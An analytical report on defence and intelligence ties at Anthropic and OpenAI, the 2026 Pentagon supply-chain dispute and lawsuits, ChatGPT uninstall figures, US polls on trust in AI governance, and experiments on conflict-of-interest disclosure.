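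Several council members still had government or defence industry ties when they joined. Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken were serving on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Anthropic has lobbied for controls on selling chips to China, a subject the commission may well want to make recommendations on. Shanahan sat on the board of Leidos, a large defence contractor. Anthropic disclosed all these posts in its announcement, but did not say whether council members would be paid or when they would stand aside.

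### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Richard Fontaine, a member of the council, also holds a more powerful role as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that works on defence, and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy.

The trust is supposed to stop the pursuit of profit from overriding Anthropic's mission. It has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and serve one-year terms. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to Anthropic's announcement of Fontaine's appointment. The trust owns a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets it elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. The board chooses and oversees the chief executive. The company must also warn the trustees before it takes certain major steps, according to the Harvard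 Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). These steps include handing over a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), an analysis of the company's certificate of incorporation by the pseudonymous writer loops.

The trust has the right to choose a majority of the board, but in early October 2026 its directors made up only half of it. One of its four directors had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally has the deciding vote in a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

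The trust's other powers are unclear. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. The pseudonymous analysis suggests that the trust would have to act through its directors. The trust's governing agreement would presumably settle the question, but it is secret. A separate voting agreement, which might restrict whom the trustees can put on the board, is also secret.

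By late October the other trustees were the former central banker Ben Bernanke, the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, and Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a health charity and chairs the trust. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, also reports that the fifth seat had been empty since August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left it to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

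Cuéllar's move is arguably a bigger problem for the trust than anyone's links to the Pentagon. Trustees are meant to be independent of the company's managers, and one who might want a job from them has a reason to keep them happy. There is no sign that this affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee. But "no financial stake" describes only a trustee's present finances, and a future job can be worth a great deal.

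As a council member, Fontaine helps Anthropic find national security work, and as a trustee he helps choose who supervises the company. If the trustees had to consider whether a profitable intelligence contract was damaging Anthropic's mission, he would be assessing the kind of business he had been asked to encourage. He could recuse himself, but the trustees would then have to decide without the member who probably knows the most about the subject.

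### A vote, an appointment and a word of advice

Although advisers have the least formal power, they can be the most useful for sales. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as US Army secretary two months earlier, as "senior counselor for national security modernization". He will advise partners on using AI for security and, according to OpenAI, help its staff understand what security institutions need. As army secretary he had pushed for the Pentagon to buy commercial software rather than commission its own.

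*OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, who sees a "trend" of hiring senior officials to strengthen the company's business with government. Because OpenAI hired Driscoll, the former Army Secretary, so soon after he resigned, it is fair to ask when they began to discuss the job. The OECD treats negotiating future work while in office as a conflict of interest, but nothing public shows that their discussions began before he resigned. He also reportedly left after clashing with Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, so he would be a strange choice if OpenAI mainly wanted good relations with the Pentagon's leadership.

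| | Board member | Trustee | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Nakasone at OpenAI | Fontaine at Anthropic | Luber at Anthropic, Driscoll at OpenAI |
| Formal power | Votes on company decisions and on who is chief executive | Votes on who fills four of seven board seats | None |
| Other influence | Sees confidential information; on the safety committee, can help stop a release | Gets early notice of some major steps and advises managers | Knows what agencies want and whom to call |
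| What outsiders can check | Membership, but not the committee's decisions | Membership, but not the trust's full terms | Membership and stated purpose |

No one in the table can commit a company to anything alone. Nakasone has one vote among several, and a trustee who dislikes a contract must persuade other trustees and then wait for the directors they appoint to act. Of the three roles, a seat on OpenAI's safety committee is where a former official's loyalties could most directly affect a safety decision. A company can ignore an adviser, and a former official who offers only contacts may help very little once a minister has made up his mind, as Anthropic found six months after it set up its council.

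### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Defense Department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept similar wording. Amodei refused on the 26th. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

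The Pentagon reasonably argued that elected governments make the laws armed forces must obey, and that a company adding its own rules is claiming a say in military operations that nobody voted to give it. Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. For instance, software can assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from data the government may lawfully buy, and "any lawful use" would permit that.

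Neither argument explains why the government did more than switch to another supplier. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a "supply chain risk", which would also affect other companies that work for the Pentagon. Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March, and Anthropic received it by email the next day. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

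### OpenAI's contract and its revision

Late on 27 February, hours after Trump's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said it too ruled out mass surveillance at home and weapons that act without human control. But it had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" wording, and relied on existing law, its own technical safeguards and the involvement of its engineers.

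Critics pointed out that this protects people only as well as the law does, and the government interprets surveillance law partly in secret. On 2 March Altman conceded that the hurried deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and announced changes. Under the new text, the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, could not use the systems unless the two sides changed the contract again.

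An agency that collects foreigners' messages will also pick up some from Americans, and the word "intentionally" could allow this. Still, the revision was a real concession, and Anthropic had lost its contract over the same issue.

The NSA clause also makes Nakasone's conflict of interest more specific. If the NSA asks for access, OpenAI will have to decide whether to reopen the contract to benefit the agency he used to run. He should recuse himself from that decision, and OpenAI could announce this without revealing anything secret.

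### The lawsuits

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington, because the department had used two separate laws against it. The cases have gone differently.

A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's actions in late March. In August she ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

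On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case concerning a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains.

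On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises the petition, in which Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when there is no evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the step, required by Congress, of notifying the company and letting it respond. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the judges for taking the meaning of key terms from a dictionary, although Congress had indicated what threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the same court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, the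 court had not answered the petition.

The two rulings do not strictly contradict each other, because a government can break one law while complying with another. Together they leave Anthropic without the Pentagon's business, even though it has a declaration that the Pentagon retaliated against it.

The dispute is evidence against measuring independence by counting ties. In February 2026 Anthropic had the council, a trustee with a defence background, a $200 million contract and special models for intelligence work, yet it did not accept the two uses. Its eleven well-connected advisers did not prevent the dispute. Most of them had served under earlier presidents, so their contacts may have been out of date.

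But the dispute covered only two clauses, so it doesn't show that Anthropic is independent in everything else. The company had agreed to the rest of the Pentagon's work, including intelligence analysis, and it went to court partly to keep the Pentagon as a customer. The dispute might also make the whole industry less independent. Other companies have now seen how refusing can hurt a company, and if one quietly drops a condition to avoid the same treatment, there will be no court record of it.

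### What a 295% rise in uninstalls means

Sensor Tower, which estimates app usage, reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. The figure can't show what share of its users ChatGPT lost, though many people took it to mean that the app had lost a huge part of its audience.

Suppose 100 people deleted the app on Friday. A 295% rise means that 395 people deleted it on Saturday. To work out what share of users that is, one also needs to know how many people had the app. The table uses invented numbers for an app with a million users.

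| Deleted on Friday | Deleted on Saturday | Rise | Share of users who deleted on Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 395 | 295% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 3,950 | 295% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 39,500 | 295% | 4% |

The loss in the bottom row is a hundred times the loss in the top one, but the headline would be the same for both. If uninstalls had returned to normal on Sunday, the surge would have added about as many lost users as ChatGPT loses in three ordinary days. Apps lose some users every day and usually gain others.

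The news site TechCrunch published Sensor Tower's figures on 2 March and compared the rise with a typical day-over-day uninstall rate of 9% over the previous 30 days. That wording is ambiguous, and later reports differ on what the 9% measures.

The 9% figure most plausibly means that the number of ChatGPT uninstalls usually rises or falls by about 9% from one day to the next. After a Friday with 100 uninstalls, an ordinary Saturday would then have between 91 and 109. A Saturday with 395 is far outside that range, so something unusual certainly happened. The figure cannot be the share of users who delete the app on a normal day, because only about 6% of the original users would then still have it after 30 days (0.91³⁰ ≈ 0.06). Nor can it mean that uninstalls were growing by 9% every day, because after 30 days they would have been about 13 times as high (1.09³⁰ ≈ 13).

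Sensor Tower's download figures are less dramatic. ChatGPT's US downloads rose by 14% on Friday, then fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday. That left them about 6% below Thursday's level, so new users were still arriving at nearly the normal rate. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, to slightly more than double Thursday's level.

Deleting an app is also a fairly small step, since it does not close an account or cancel a subscription, and the person can still use ChatGPT in a browser or reinstall the app later.

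### The strikes on Iran, the boycott and the rankings

On the same Saturday, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Someone who deleted ChatGPT that day might have been objecting to OpenAI's contract, to the war, or to Trump's treatment of Anthropic, and the uninstall count doesn't distinguish between these motives. They could also have reinforced each other, since a deal to supply AI to the military is more alarming while it is bombing a country.

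Claude's downloads had already jumped on the Friday, before the attack, so the war cannot explain the whole shift. Figures for other AI companies that supply the Pentagon would help separate the effect of the war from that of the contract. The contract is the better explanation if only ChatGPT lost users, because people reacting mainly to the war should have left Google's and xAI's chatbots as well.

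An organised boycott, QuitGPT, was also under way. It had started earlier in the year in response to a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political fund that supports Trump, and to the US immigration enforcement agency's use of OpenAI's technology. Some of the people who left that weekend had therefore been angry with OpenAI before it had any agreement about classified networks.

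QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken part within days of the deal, and later put the number at 2.5 million. Nobody else can check these totals, which include people who signed up on the campaign's website or shared its message as well as those who cancelled a subscription. A person who did all three might be counted more than once, and people who had never used ChatGPT could also sign up. The totals are reasonable evidence that the campaign reached a lot of people, but they don't show how many customers OpenAI lost.

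Claude reached first place among free apps in Apple's US store on the same Saturday. The chart mainly reflects recent downloads, not how many people use an app. A small app can overtake a much larger one after a few days of heavy downloads, particularly since most people who want the larger app already have it. Claude had also received a lot of publicity that week because Trump and Hegseth were denouncing its maker.

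### What the users were objecting to

The weekend's figures are still some evidence of distrust. O'Neill's test of trust is whether people act on their suspicions when they have an alternative. Here users could switch to a free alternative in about a minute, and the number who acted was well beyond normal variation. Nakasone's appointment in 2024 is not known to have caused anything similar, even though Snowden had bluntly told the public to stop trusting the company. A Pentagon contract in the middle of a public fight seems to have bothered users more than a former spy chief on the board.

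Many of them then moved to Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, had former CIA, NSA and Pentagon officials on its advisory council and was trying to keep its own military contract. They may not have known this, or they may have thought that the conditions on a tie matter more than the tie itself, which is a sensible view and roughly the one Anthropic was defending. The uninstall data cannot show which explanation is right or whether either company deserved more trust.

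It is also unclear whether the effect on users lasted. The well-known figures cover a single weekend, and none of them show whether the people who left came back or whether those who tried Claude were still using it in the summer. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so the quarrel had evidently not ruined it, but the valuation is weak evidence of why people chose a particular chatbot. The clearest lasting change is in OpenAI's contract, which Altman revised two days after the surge in uninstalls. Critics were also attacking the wording at the time, so there is no way to tell how much users contributed to the revision.

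## Surveys: whom the public and AI researchers trust

Uninstall figures cover only people who had an app and cared enough to delete it. Surveys also cover everyone else, and they give little sign that a military tie lowers trust among Americans in general. Distrust is more common among AI researchers, Democrats and young people, and the public is more wary of intelligence agencies than of the armed forces. But this evidence is indirect, because pollsters have asked about armies, agencies, companies and unnamed experts, and there seems to be no published poll about METR or the British and American government institutes.

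### Americans in 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 for a report by GovAI (2019), a research centre then at Oxford University. They asked how much confidence people had in various bodies "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". Each person rated five bodies drawn at random from a list of 15. About 600 to 730 people rated each body, so gaps of less than five or six points may be due to chance.

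| Body | A great deal or a fair amount of confidence | No confidence | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | 13% | 15% |
| US military | 49% | 14% | 12% |
| Technology companies | 44% | 15% | 12% |
| A non-profit, such as OpenAI | 40% | 14% | 23% |
| NSA | 38% | 23% | 13% |
| FBI | 35% | 27% | 12% |
| CIA | 35% | 26% | 13% |
| US civilian government | 30% | 24% | 14% |

OpenAI, then a non-profit with no commercial arm or Pentagon contract, was the closest thing on the list to an AI safety organisation. A pop-up note explained that it "seeks to develop safe AI". Nearly a quarter of respondents had no opinion about it. Among those with an opinion, 52% had confidence in the non-profit and 43% in the NSA. The difference is real but modest, given that Snowden had exposed the NSA's surveillance five years earlier.

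Respondents had less confidence in the civilian government than in the NSA. An ordinary ministry would therefore not have started with more goodwill than an intelligence agency in 2018, although critics tend to treat intelligence links as the most damaging kind of state tie. Facebook scored lowest of all, with 41% of respondents having no confidence in it.

The survey also asked whom people trusted to manage AI, which is closer to what a safety institute does. The answer options did not include the military or the intelligence agencies, so the results don't show whether people who trusted the military to build AI also wanted it to oversee AI.

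### Machine-learning researchers

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked a similar question of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. Respondents rated how much they would trust each body to serve the public if it were "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI".

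On a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), researchers working in America gave the US military 0.73, while the American public had given it 1.56. Researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, giving it 1.74 compared with the public's 1.06.

The wording of the two surveys differed slightly, but probably not enough to explain a gap this large. Education does not explain much of it either. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 54% of college graduates trusted the military to use technology responsibly, compared with 60% of other Americans.

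A better explanation is that researchers may have to build what the military uses. In 2018, Google decided not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing images, after more than 3,000 employees signed a petition against it. In the survey, 59% of researchers supported that decision and 9% opposed it. Their objections depended heavily on the task. While 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% work on military logistics. Researchers therefore seem to object more to weapons work than to surveillance work, even though the public trusts the military more than intelligence agencies.

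This matters to AI safety organisations because they recruit from the same profession. In the survey, 31% of researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Saying this is easier than resigning, and a safety evaluator is unlikely to be building weapons. Even so, a military tie that voters barely notice could deter some of the people an evaluator wants to employ.

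The survey overrepresents academics, who were more likely to reply than researchers in companies, and its answers are now seven years old. Many AI researchers have since joined companies that sell to armed forces. This may have changed their views, or they may have chosen employers that matched the views they already held. The survey also had a state tie, since the Minerva Research Initiative, a Defense Department programme, helped fund it along with Open Philanthropy, but it still found low trust in the military.

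### Soldiers, spies and political parties in 2026

YouGov's poll on technology is the most useful recent one for comparing trust in security agencies and companies. Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens, "How much do you trust the following to use technology responsibly?" The table shows the combined share who answered "a great deal" or "somewhat".

| | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
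|---|---|---|---|---|
| The military | 58% | 47% | 52% | 77% |
| Technology companies | 47% | 44% | 44% | 54% |
| Intelligence agencies | 42% | 39% | 37% | 53% |
| The US government | 37% | 29% | 32% | 50% |

The question was about technology in general, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2018 question. But the order is the same, with the military first, followed by technology companies, the intelligence agencies and the government.

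If people transferred their opinion of an agency to any organisation linked with it, a military tie would increase Republicans' trust in an AI company. It would make almost no difference to Democrats, who trust the military about as much as they trust technology companies. A tie to an intelligence agency would slightly reduce trust in the company among Democrats and independents.

But people may not transfer their opinions like this. Someone can trust the army to look after its own equipment and still not want it to influence an evaluator testing a model the army has bought. Trust in an institution doesn't even extend to everything it does itself. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, found 51% against "the military using AI to select military targets" and 36% in favour. On military surveillance "for security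 purposes", people split 45% to 44%.

Opinion varies by age as well as by party. Americans born between 1997 and 2008 opposed using AI to select targets by 69% to 24%, and using it for military surveillance by 58% to 36%. In YouGov's poll, 51% of people under 30 trusted the military with technology, compared with 72% of those aged 65 or over. An AI company whose users are mostly young could therefore lose more from a defence contract than one would expect from the national average.

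The differences between parties probably depend a good deal on who is president. According to AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), the share of Republicans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while among Democrats it fell from 72% to 41%. Most of the agencies' staff and duties cannot have changed that much in two years. A safety institute's link to the government may therefore reassure one party and worry the other, and an election may reverse this even if the institute changes nothing.

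### Independent experts

When pollsters ask people to choose who should control AI, independent experts usually come first, but the size of their lead depends on the question.

Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), a survey of 1,976 adults on 25 February, asked whom people trusted most on decisions about AI. An independent scientific or ethics review board got 22%, the military and AI companies got 14% each, and 25% weren't sure. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, let people pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside government and the AI industry got 48%, a new federal agency 33%, and AI companies 21%. Letting people choose three answers raises the percentage for each,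 so the increase from 22% to 48% doesn't necessarily show a change in opinion.

Navigator's question comes closest to asking about evaluators. On a strict reading, its most popular answer, independent experts, rules out AISI and leaves METR, which relies on AI companies for access, as a borderline case. However, "independent" is a flattering word, and few people would say they preferred experts who were not independent. The result shows that people like the idea of independence, but not which ties would make them decide that a particular organisation lacked it. The 33% who chose a federal agency evidently did not think that being part of government disqualified an organisation.

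Other surveys had similar results. Fathom (2025), a non-profit that works on AI governance, found that 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI and 35% trusted the federal government to do so effectively. In 2025, Gallup found that majorities supported both independent expert testing and government rules. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, people preferred scientific organisations and national regulators to the companies developing it.

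Fathom reports similar support for independent experts in both parties. But a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults, conducted in October 2025, found that the parties differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Many of the independent experts would be scientists, so this shared support could break down once specific experts are named and publish findings that people dislike.

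Distrust of companies is more widespread than distrust of the military. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports that distrust of big technology companies crosses party lines, and Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen. In the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

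In that poll, 24% had "a lot" or "some" trust in AI companies' leaders, about half the share who trusted technology companies in YouGov's poll. Some of the difference may reflect events between February and September. But the polls also asked about different groups, and people tend to think better of a company that makes their phone than of the executives who run AI firms.

### Polls on the Pentagon dispute

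Pollsters conducted several surveys on the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon within three weeks. Morning Consult ran one for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, two days before Hegseth's deadline. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026) covers a poll conducted for the *Economist* on 6–9 March, after the Pentagon had formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) covers a poll from 8–12 March. In all of them, more people supported the company's position than the Pentagon's, but the partisan gap widened as the questions became more specific.

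| Poll and sample | What people supported | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 1,976 adults | Companies have a responsibility to set limits, even if the government objects | 73% | 65% |
| Morning Consult, same sample | Companies may restrict uses such as domestic surveillance, rather than having to give the military full access | 58% | 43% |
| YouGov, 1,563 adult citizens | Companies may restrict military use, rather than the military using AI "any way it wants" | 64% | 24% |
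| Change Research, 1,541 registered voters | Anthropic's side of the dispute, rather than Hegseth's | 78% | 14% |

The gap between the parties grows from 8 points to 64. Trump's public attack on Anthropic, which came after the first poll and before the other two, may have caused some of this. Naming Hegseth must have mattered too. AI was not otherwise a very partisan subject. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even in October few people thought either party was better at handling it.

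Republicans in Change Research's survey sided with Hegseth over Anthropic by 62% to 14%, although Change Research claims in its summary that support for Anthropic holds across party lines. Independents sided with Anthropic by 60% to 17%, and voters from military families did so by 44% to 35%. The result for military families suggests that people close to the armed forces can still favour limits on military use of AI.

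Supporting Anthropic also did not necessarily mean distrusting the military. In the two polls, 78% of Democrats took Anthropic's side and 47% trusted the military with technology. If the polls reached similar people, at least a quarter of Democrats held both views. They presumably objected to the terms of Anthropic's tie to the military or to Hegseth.

Surveillance divides the parties much less than weapons do. In a poll of 1,251 likely voters on 6–8 March by the advocacy group Demand Progress (2026), 53% opposed letting the government force AI companies to give unrestricted access for military operations. 66% of voters, including 52% of Republicans, opposed forcing access for analysing Americans' personal data. In Morning Consult's survey, 74% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant is unconstitutional. A link to an agency like the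 NSA could therefore worry people in both parties if they associated the agency with domestic spying.

Sponsors of these polls often had a position to promote. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026) presents a Morning Consult survey of 2,200 adults conducted on 6–8 March. One of the group's executives had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. A sponsor chooses the questions and the headline, though having a position doesn't make the numbers wrong.

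Press releases can also misstate which group a survey figure describes. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 50% of Americans regarded penalising Anthropic as overreach and 35% thought it necessary. Morning Consult's memo gives those figures for people who had heard of the dispute. Among all adults, they were 47% and 29%.

In late February, 56% of respondents told Morning Consult that they had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot. METR and the government safety institutes get far less publicity than the dispute did. If a pollster asked about them, most people would be reacting to the description in the question, and a description that mentioned GCHQ would probably get different answers from one that mentioned scientists.

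### Other countries

There is less evidence from outside the United States, and it is even less direct. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in several countries whether they trusted their own country "to regulate the use of AI effectively". The share who did was 89% in India, 74% in Indonesia and 72% in Israel, but only 22% in Greece. Americans were almost evenly divided.

Knowledge of AI does little to explain high trust in a country to regulate it. In India only 14% of adults had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. Most Indians who trusted their country to regulate AI were probably expressing general confidence in their government. Pew's figures therefore do not show how Indians or Greeks would react to a former intelligence official running a testing institute.

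## Experiments: what disclosure does to trust and to advice

Polls can show whom people trust, but not whether an organisation would gain or lose trust by disclosing a tie. Comparing organisations that disclose with those that don't is little help, because they differ in other ways. A careful evaluator may publish its list of funders and also run better tests, and readers may trust it because of the tests. Another may publish its list only after an embarrassing newspaper story, which would have caused both the disclosure and the distrust.

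Experiments avoid this problem. Researchers give everyone the same report, disclose the interest to a randomly chosen half, and compare the two halves. Nobody seems to have done this with an AI safety organisation, so the evidence comes from studies of doctors, paid guessing games and foreign broadcasters. These studies examine whether people trust the speaker, whether they believe or act on the message, and whether the speaker behaves differently after disclosing. Disclosure can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another.

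### The coin jars

The best-known experiment, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), measured how advisers behaved as well as how people responded to their advice. The participants were 147 students from Carnegie Mellon University, who acted as either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, and could earn up to $5 for accurately guessing its value. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

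In one version, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. Only one of these two versions disclosed the conflict, in large bold type just under the adviser's suggestion. Cain reports the averages in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

| | Shared interest | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
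|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's final estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per jar | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

When the conflict was hidden, estimators settled on a figure $3.35 below the average suggestion. When they knew about it, they went $6.02 below, so the warning made them take off an extra $2.67. But advisers had meanwhile raised their suggestions by $4.00. The final estimates therefore went up:

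$4.00 − $2.67 = $1.33

A rise of $1.33 could easily be due to chance in a group this small, but the increase in estimators' errors is much less likely to be chance. Estimators also earned about a fifth less when they knew of the conflict, though the statistical significance of that result is borderline.

The jars held $18.16 on average. The table shows that estimators who knew of the conflict were almost exactly right on average, yet made the largest errors. This is possible because a guess that is $7 too high and another that is $7 too low average out to the right answer. Advisers with no reason to mislead also tended to undervalue the jars, so an inflated suggestion was sometimes closer to the truth than an honest one. To account for this, Cain measured errors against the unconflicted advisers' private estimates. The average error was then $4.52 with the conflict hidden and $6.20 with it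 disclosed, so disclosure still increased the error.

A second study, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better than coins. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and conflicted advisers who had to disclose wrote out the disclosure by hand. Their advice was $51,562 above their own private estimates, compared with $31,351 when the conflict was not disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but they earned less, 87 cents per house compared with $1.37. Telling everyone the true price after some rounds did not noticeably help, although there may have been too few rounds to learn from.

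### Why advisers exaggerated, and when they may not

Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers may exaggerate to compensate for the discount they expect listeners to apply. Disclosure may also ease an adviser's conscience, because the listener has had fair warning. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both mechanisms in further studies and again found that disclosure can backfire.

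Listeners find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people lived in the United States, then 281 million. They first saw a suggested answer that was either 50% above or 50% below the correct one. Some learned that the person suggesting it was trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

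Disclosure has worked better in other experiments. Koch and Schmidt found that it reduced bias when advisers could gain or lose a reputation, and Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice. Sah found that it helped when advisers followed a norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt, for example, gave advisers a narrow range for the true value, so anyone who suggested a figure outside it was plainly lying, whereas the coin-jar advisers had a wide range, so a high suggestion could have been an honest mistake.

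The objection is sound, because most biased experts believe what they are saying. It also shows that disclosure is likely to work when somebody can later check the advice and the adviser has a reputation to lose. Cain was defending his own earlier experiments, and the article declares no conflicts of interest. That is normal practice, and Rodwin would presumably accept it, since he doesn't count attachment to a theory as a conflict.

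Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed too. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions for several kinds of branded and generic drugs. A later federal law requiring drug companies to report their payments to doctors had little effect on the average payment but led companies to pay fewer doctors larger amounts. In states that required public disclosure, payments fell among doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose among those who had accepted more. Perhaps doctors decided that small gifts weren't worth the embarrassment. Governments did not assign these laws at random, so other changes may explain some of these results.

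### Following advice that people trust less

Disclosure can lower trust and still make people more likely to do what the adviser wants. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain showed this in *The Burden of Disclosure* with 120 pairs of strangers in Pittsburgh. One person in each pair advised the other, who chose between two dice, each offering a set of small prizes. Die A was clearly better, and 98% of people in a trial run preferred it. Conflicted advisers won a prize of their own only if the other person chose die B. Some had to disclose this on the advice form, and others had to keep quiet. The choosers could see all the prizes and chose in front of the adviser.

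When the adviser disclosed the conflict, 76% chose the worse die, compared with 42% when it stayed hidden. Yet among people whose adviser had recommended die B, disclosure lowered agreement that the adviser had put their interests first, from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale. Disclosure also made them more uncomfortable about refusing and less pleased with their choice.

The prizes were small, so giving one up to be polite cost little. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 62 pairs, mostly students in North Carolina, and a top prize of $50. The effect was larger. When the conflict was hidden, 30% chose the worse die, compared with 75% when the adviser disclosed it.

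Sah and colleagues compare the disclosure to a beggar's request. Once the adviser has said "I get nothing if you choose die A", choosing A means openly refusing to help. In a third experiment, with 72 pairs, some choosers learned of the conflict from their printed instructions and knew that the adviser was unaware they had been told. Only 53% of them chose the worse die, compared with 75% when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person. Trust was about equally low in both groups, so disclosure by a third party gave people the same warning with less pressure.

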